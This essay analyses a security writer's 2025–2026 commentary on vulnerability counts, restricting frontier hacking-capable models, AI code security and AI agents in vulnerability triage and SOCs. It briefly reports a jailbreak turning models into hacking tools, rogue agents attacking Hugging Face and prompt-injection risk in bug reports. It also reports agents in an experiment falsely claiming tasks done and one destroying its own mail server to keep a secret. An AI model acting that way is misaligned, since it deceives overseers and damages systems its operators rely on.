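Hughes often uses the number of published CVEs to show how many flaws are being reported, and one of his figures is wrong. *The Receipts Are In* says that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 59,000 new CVEs for 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026), that forecast was for 2026, with a median of 59,427 and a 90 percent range from 30,012 to 117,673. DRJ's *FIRST Releases Vulnerability Forecast for 2025, Predicting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities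 and Exposures* (2025) gives FIRST's forecast for 2025 as 45,505. The actual total was 48,185. Hughes gives the right year in the article on the UK tests, so this looks like a slip. The error inflates the trend, because 59,427 would be 23 percent more than the 2025 total, and Hughes writes of an increase of roughly 50 percent.

By mid-2026, FIRST expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) says the count was running more than 46 percent above the original forecast. Jerry Gamblin's data page, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), measures this against a baseline of 43,757 for the year, but FIRST's new total is only about 10 percent above the median it announced in February.

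Gamblin, who works on the forecasts, also denies that software suddenly became less secure. He attributes the excess almost entirely to two organizations that had greatly scaled up their work. A CVE count can rise because people find more flaws or because they give numbers to flaws that would once have gone unlisted.

Hughes (2026) took up the point in the subtitle of a June podcast with Gamblin: "The count is exploding, the exploitable risk is flat". Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of CVEs rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubles while the share halves, the number of critical flaws stays the same. The steady KEV lists support Gamblin's point better, because a critical rating measures severity rather than exploitation.

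Even harmless entries take time to process. NIST, the US agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, added details to a record 42,000 CVEs in 2025 and still fell behind. In April 2026 it moved about 29,000 waiting entries to a "Not Scheduled" category. It now gives priority to flaws known to be exploited and flaws in federal or other critical software. An organization that relied on the database to describe every flaw now has to look elsewhere, even if the danger it faces has not changed.

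### Who should have the strongest models

At first Hughes supported keeping Mythos from the public. In April, Resilient Cyber called Anthropic's caution "warranted" and asked for openness about who got access. In May Hughes called withholding the model "genuinely responsible" but added that it also protected Anthropic from competition. OpenAI had meanwhile chosen a looser approach, offering defenders a model that refused fewer requests if they proved their identity and professional need.

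The dispute intensified in June, when Anthropic launched two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within days the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign access, and Anthropic's models went offline worldwide on June 12. News reports linked the order to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could turn the models into hacking tools. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The government lifted the restrictions after about 18 days.

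#### The case against restriction

Hughes responded on June 23 in *Cybersecurity's Friendly Fire Problem*, published by Resilient Cyber. He compares the order to a company that bans a useful program and then finds its staff using it on personal accounts, which the company can't monitor. For AI, the uncontrolled option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. Hughes's example is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Users can train away its safeguards, and no provider logs their activity or can close their accounts.

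An AI company can catch attackers who use its own service. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. It banned the accounts and notified those affected. Hughes says nobody would have known about the campaign if it had run on a private model. This claim is too strong, since victims and incident responders also detect attacks, but they would have lacked Anthropic's view across all the targets.

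Defenders, however, tend to follow the rules and so lose access to the tool. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless for this reason. Safeguards inside a model can have a similar effect. When Fable 5 returned in July, a filter sent suspicious requests to an older model, and Resilient Cyber's *How America Talked Itself Into Chinese Open Source AI* (2026) says that security researchers were having legitimate work diverted. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a more serious case, in which rogue OpenAI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face found another US company's model too restricted to help, so it turned to a Chinese open model.

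Hughes's claim that attackers already have equivalent models is the weak point. The evidence for GLM-5.2 comes mainly from programming tests, and Hughes concedes that it trails on the longest and hardest tasks. A complete network attack is such a task. Hughes also cites an AISLE experiment in which all eight models, some of them small and cheap, detected the FreeBSD flaw. But those models were tested on a flaw that Mythos had already located. When the security company Semgrep tried five models on Mythos's discoveries, none found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Hughes reported this in April and concluded that the strongest models had a real advantage in discovery, but the July article omits that qualification.

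#### The case for staged release

Supporters of staged release want to use that edge while it lasts. They argue that a model that finds flaws helps whoever has it first, so defenders should get time to find and fix flaws before everyone has it. The think tank CEPS (2026) puts the lag between closed and open models at six months and calls it a window for defenders to prepare. Firefox is the best example, with 271 flaws fixed before the public had access to a model as strong as Mythos.

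Staged release also lets a company reverse a mistake. A company can withdraw a model it hosts or add a filter, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives this as a reason for mandatory safety tests before the release of any frontier model, open or closed. Hughes calls the point "real and worth taking seriously", but notes that Anthropic sells access to its models and would gain from limits on open competitors. He also argues that US rules would not affect Chinese models people have already downloaded. That is true of GLM-5.2, but it does not settle whether a developer should release the next, more capable model.

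Cost also gives defenders some protection. Nathan Lambert, who opposes restrictions on open models, points out in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a model like Mythos needs expensive hardware. Far fewer people could run one than download it. Well-funded criminals and governments could still run one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking ability within a year.

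The hardest practical problem is deciding who counts as a defender. Large companies joined Glasswing, but a small hospital or a lone maintainer was unlikely to get in. Adding partners also makes a leak more likely. Within weeks of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos through a contractor's employee, though apparently not for hacking.

Hughes's case is strongest against a sudden order like the one in June, which took the models away from defenders who were already using them. It is weaker against a staged release that widens quickly, because defenders get access before attackers do. How much that helps depends on how quickly they can fix the flaws. In six months, Mozilla can ship several versions of Firefox, but a volunteer maintainer who has asked for fewer reports may still be working through the first batch when open models catch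 up.

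## Advice to defenders on using AI, 2025 to 2026

AI also writes new code, which can contain new flaws. In *Fast and Flawed*, published in Resilient Cyber on August 1, 2025, Hughes discussed a study by Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Veracode gave 80 coding tasks in four programming languages to more than 100 language models. Each task had more than one possible solution and tested for one of four types of flaw, such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The instructions did not mention security. Veracode checked the results with its own scanner.

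Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that AI models wrote insecure code in 45 percent of cases, and that larger or newer models did no better. The failure rate for cross-site scripting was 86 percent. Hughes writes that the findings were "pretty consistent" across programming languages, but in the same article he repeats Veracode's question about why Java did significantly worse.

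Veracode chose tasks where a model could easily go wrong, so its 45 percent vulnerability rate may not hold for all AI-written code. Veracode also didn't compare models with people. Hughes later cited a comparison by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, that found 1.4 times as many critical security issues in AI-written changes as in human ones. The best independent support he cites is BaxBench, a test from the university ETH Zurich. Even the best models gave wrong or vulnerable answers 62 percent of the time, and about half of the programs that worked could be exploited.

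Veracode has repeated its test. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) found that most new models still wrote secure code only 50 to 59 percent of the time, though GPT-5 reached 70 percent and GPT-5 Mini 72. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter But Not Safer* (2026) put the overall rate at 56 percent, only one point higher than in the first study. That figure covers many models, so it is weak evidence about the strongest ones. Veracode also acknowledged that asking for secure code might have improved the results. Hughes agrees, but replies that most developers don't ask.

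### Claude Code Security

In February 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches for people to review, according to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026). Conventional scanners look for known patterns, as CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* explains. Claude instead traces how data moves through a program and how the program's parts interact. It can therefore detect, for example, that a billing page never checks whether an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. Claude tries to disprove each finding before reporting it.

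Shares in several security companies fell within hours. In Resilient Cyber's *Claude Code Security*, Hughes called the tool a meaningful step forward but argued that finding flaws had never been the bottleneck. Companies judge engineering managers on how much their teams ship, so new features usually take priority over security fixes. Even an AI-written patch needs testing and approval, which happen "at organizational speed, not model speed".

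Suppose a team learns of 100 flaws a month and fixes 80, so its backlog grows by 20. If a better scanner finds 150 and the team still fixes 80, the backlog grows by 70. The extra 50 flaws were already in the code, so knowing about them doesn't make the company less secure. But the longer list does harm if it delays the repair of dangerous flaws or if many of the findings are false. In NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Justin Cappos, who helped design a US government contest for AI security tools, says the tools did better than expected but calls many AI bug reports "a lot of junk".

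Hughes also recommends having language models check the findings of conventional scanners, rather than using either tool alone. In research he cites, this removed 91 to 98 percent of the false alarms. He wants someone other than the model that wrote the code to check it, because the same model may have the same blind spots. The software company SonarSource found that code written by Claude Opus 4.6 had 55 percent more vulnerabilities for its length than code from its predecessor, although Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

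*Claude Code Security Evolution* (Tanner, 2026) reports that by May, Anthropic had renamed the tool Claude Security and opened it to business customers as a public beta. Those customers patched their own code quickly, which suggests that discovery and repair can speed up together, though the unpatched flaws Glasswing found in open-source software fit Hughes's argument better.

### Reachability analysis

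Hughes's main complaint about scanning source code is that it cannot show which flaws matter in a running system. Reachability analysis partly addresses this by checking whether an application can run the vulnerable code.

Suppose an online shop uses an image library with a flaw in the function that opens TIFF files. The analysis starts where the shop's code receives requests and follows every function call from there. If no chain of calls leads to the TIFF function, an attacker can't trigger the flaw through the shop, and the upgrade can wait. The next release might add such a call, so the team has to repeat the check whenever the code changes. The analysis can also miss calls that a program puts together only while running.

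Hughes cites a finding by Endor Labs, which sells reachability analysis, that 92 percent of vulnerabilities are "purely noise" without context. He credits reachability analysis, but the context he lists also includes known exploitation, EPSS scores, existing exploits and available fixes, so reachability alone probably rules out a smaller share. Whether a fix is available is also a poor test of danger, because attackers can still use a flaw that has no patch.

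Hughes was chief security adviser to Endor Labs in 2024, and it is unclear whether he still held the role when the article appeared. The article cites the company's research twice and its chief executive twice without mentioning the connection. There are other commercial ties. That week's newsletter, Resilient Cyber (2026), carried promotional copy for Maze, which sells AI agents for fixing vulnerabilities. In 2025 Resilient Cyber promoted an event run by Cycode, an application security company, with Hughes as a speaker.

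The numbers may still be right, but these ties are a reason to check them. Datadog, another vendor, found that only 20 percent of "critical" vulnerabilities were exploitable in running systems, and CISA's KEV list contains only a small fraction of published flaws. This evidence supports the general point but doesn't confirm the figure of 92 percent. In Hughes's view, US policy has moved the same way. He credited a June 2026 federal directive, BOD 26-04, with replacing compliance based on CVSS scores with "Actual Risk Management".

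### Autonomous vulnerability management

On June 9, 2026, Hughes argued in Resilient Cyber that AI agents should take over much of this sorting. The article promotes the Zero Day Agent, made by the newsletter's partner Zafran. The flaw in n8n described earlier can illustrate the process, with invented details about the company:

1. The agent picks up the notice about n8n within hours of publication.
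2. It searches the company's software inventory and records of what is running, and finds n8n on six servers.
3. It checks whether the internet can reach each server and whether firewalls or other defenses would stop the attack. Four of the six are protected.
4. It records why those four can wait. For the other two, it opens repair tickets with the evidence and a recommended fix.
5. If company policy allows, it blocks outside access to the two exposed servers until someone installs the upgrade.

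People decide in advance which actions the agent may take, how severe a flaw must be to trigger them, and which changes need approval. A company might let the agent add a firewall rule immediately but require approval before it restarts the payment system. Hughes argues that companies that insist on reviewing every repair decision accept being slower than attackers.

Hughes also adopts a five-stage maturity model from a Zafran white paper:

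| Stage | How the organization works |
|---|---|
| 1 | Runs scanners, counts CVEs and writes reports |
| 2 | Ranks flaws, usually by CVSS score |
| 3 | Adds threat intelligence and information about its own systems |
| 4 | Continuously looks for exposures, tests whether they matter and organizes repairs |
| 5 | Lets AI agents carry out urgent, high-volume work within limits set by people |

He puts most organizations he talks to between stages 2 and 4. Threat intelligence comes in at stage 3, whereas it came last in the 2024 book's model.

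Hughes writes that the agent cuts response from weeks to hours, but those hours cover only finding the affected machines, assessing them and assigning the work. His description of Zafran's product ends with the repair ticket, before anyone has tested or installed the patch, even though he calls remediation the biggest bottleneck. The agent could still save a lot of labor, since detection and ranking took about two-thirds of the hands-on time per flaw in the Ponemon survey. But opening a ticket faster does not shorten the wait for a maintenance window. In the n8n example, only blocking outside access protects the exposed servers within hours, and the block could also lock out legitimate users.

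The article's main statistic also comes from Zafran, whose data suggest that about 90 percent of critical vulnerabilities are not exploitable in a given environment once existing defenses are taken into account. Hughes cites no independent test of this. Datadog's figure would leave 20 percent to fix instead of 10, although the two companies may define "exploitable" differently.

A defense can also stop working. Someone may change the firewall rule, or an attacker may get in through another flaw and reach the server from inside the network, as the book's chapter on chaining describes. A dismissed finding therefore needs to be reviewed again whenever the defenses around it change.

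### When the agent is wrong

In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 critical findings, 100 of which are exploitable. Its agent correctly dismisses the other 900 but also wrongly dismisses 5 percent of the exploitable ones. The team fixes the remaining 95, and 5 exploitable flaws stay open.

That is still much better than working without the agent. A team that had time for only 300 findings and couldn't tell which were exploitable would leave about 70 of the 100 open. But an attacker may need only one, and the five are now among 905 findings that the company considers safe.

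The team could check a random sample of the dismissals. Reviewing 100 would give it about a 44 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to review around 400. People in the Ponemon survey estimated that prioritization takes 28 minutes per finding, and at that rate 400 reviews would take one person more than four weeks of full-time work. Sampling works better when the mistakes share a cause. If the agent misread one firewall rule and dismissed all five flaws because of it, finding one mistake would probably lead the team to the other four. It would also make sense to check internet-facing systems first.

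Requiring approval for changes would catch none of the five dismissals, because a dismissal changes nothing and so needs no approval. Approval protects against harmful changes, such as a patch that would take down the payment system. A careful policy would also require a person to confirm dismissals on the most important systems.

Human approval only helps if people review what they are approving. In February, Hughes reported Anthropic's finding that more than 40 percent of the time, experienced users of Claude Code let it act without asking. He wrote that this "should alarm us". The June proposal fits that warning because it sets limits before the agent starts, but approving hundreds of requests could cause the decision fatigue described in the book.

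Agents can also be wrong about their own work. The same issue of Resilient Cyber covers an experiment in which university researchers gave five agents email accounts and control of computers for two weeks. Some agents reported tasks as finished when they were not, and one destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret. A company should therefore check a repair independently before closing the ticket.

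### AI triage at Elastic

On July 28, 2026, Hughes returned to the sorting problem in the article "Triage at Machine Speed". According to its subtitle, triage by AI agents may be "how defenders finally keep pace" with AI-driven discovery.

The software company Elastic pays outsiders to report flaws in its products. It used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but more than 1,390 arrived in the first half of 2026, many of them written by AI. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a typical report. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that does the initial review for about $2 per report.

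Claude first assesses whether the reported flaw is real, who could realistically exploit it and whether that attacker would gain anything new. A separate review then reaches its own conclusion before it is given the first one. If the report looks promising, the system tries to reproduce the attack on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. A person makes the final decision on every report.

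The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85 percent of 764 past reports. Elastic had tuned the rules on its whole history of more than 3,300 reports, which probably included those 764, so the system may do worse on new reports. Agreement can also be misleading when most reports are invalid. If only 20 of 100 reports were valid, a system that rejected everything would agree with the engineers 80 percent of the time and miss every real flaw.

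The most important number is the share of valid reports that the system rejects, which was 5 percent in the invented example. Elastic does not give this share, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. On a sample of 300 past reports, the system was 84 percent accurate, and 68 percent of the reports it accepted were valid. Elastic also says that the system rejects about 70 percent of reports at the first stage. If it accepts the other 30 of every 100, about 20 of those are valid and 10 are not. An accuracy of 84 percent means 16 mistakes per 100 reports. Ten of these are the invalid reports it accepted, so the other 6 would be valid reports it rejected, or almost a quarter of the 26 valid reports. The figures don't all describe the same set of reports, so the true share could be quite different, but 5 percent looks too low.

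Elastic can tolerate such mistakes because a person reviews every rejection. It also doesn't let the agent post replies or close reports, partly because a report might contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent. Elastic argues that nobody should let AI close these reports alone, which is stricter than Hughes's proposal. The two positions apply to different situations. A newly reported flaw in Elastic's software is usually not public yet, so a day's delay matters less than it would for a published flaw that attackers are already using.

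The system had been running for only weeks, and Elastic had not yet published its accuracy on new reports. Elastic also built it partly to test a product it sells.

### AI in the SOC

Finding and fixing flaws will not stop every attack, so Hughes also wants AI agents in the security operations center, or SOC, the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Speed matters there. The February newsletter cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that after breaking into one machine, criminals took 29 minutes on average to move to another.

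An analyst or agent investigating an alert has to search logs, the records of what happened on each system. Many companies keep logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which often charges by the amount of data, so they save money by discarding some logs or keeping them for only a few weeks. In *The Data Layer Is the New Battleground for the Agentic SOC* (Resilient Cyber, June 2, 2026), Hughes argues that agents need complete logs and fast searches. An agent may run 20 to 30 searches in one investigation. If each search took 30 minutes, 25 of them would take more than 12 hours. Cutting each search to two minutes would reduce the total to 50 minutes, which is still longer than CrowdStrike's 29-minute figure.

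The finance company Ramp achieved the drop from 30 minutes to under two by moving to Scanner.dev, a log storage product. Ramp also extended its searchable history from 15 days to a year. The article promotes Scanner.dev, another named partner of Resilient Cyber, and its figures come from the vendor and its customers. The figures are good evidence of faster searches, but neither they nor a Scanner.dev founder's claim that agents run 80 percent of the platform's searches shows that agents catch more attacks.

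The most concrete benefit comes from Notion, a maker of workplace software, whose agent Scruff investigates alerts and saves the security team more than six hours a week. Hughes also writes that Scruff handles the workload of several on-call analysts. Six hours is less than one working day, so either those analysts spent little time on alerts or people still do much of the work. Elastic advertises a larger improvement in its own SOC, where the accuracy of AI alert triage rose from 60 to 92 percent. As with the vulnerability reports, the number of real attacks that triage misses matters more than its overall accuracy.

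Hughes admits that the agents are so new that nobody fully understands how they fail, and that serious incidents still need human judgment. Vendors were cautious too. In spring 2026, VentureBeat reported that five of the new SOC agents from Splunk, a maker of SIEM software, would remain in alpha or prerelease through June. An executive at Cisco, which owns Splunk, said a lack of trust was the biggest obstacle to wider use.

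On August 10, Hughes criticized companies for still using spreadsheets and chat threads to coordinate their response to confirmed attacks when attackers move so quickly. Jones (2026) reported in December, in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, that researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells incident response, had also warned that security teams would need structural changes to handle the workload. An agent can assemble the evidence in minutes, but if only one manager is allowed to take the payroll system offline, the company still has to reach that manager, even in the middle of the night.
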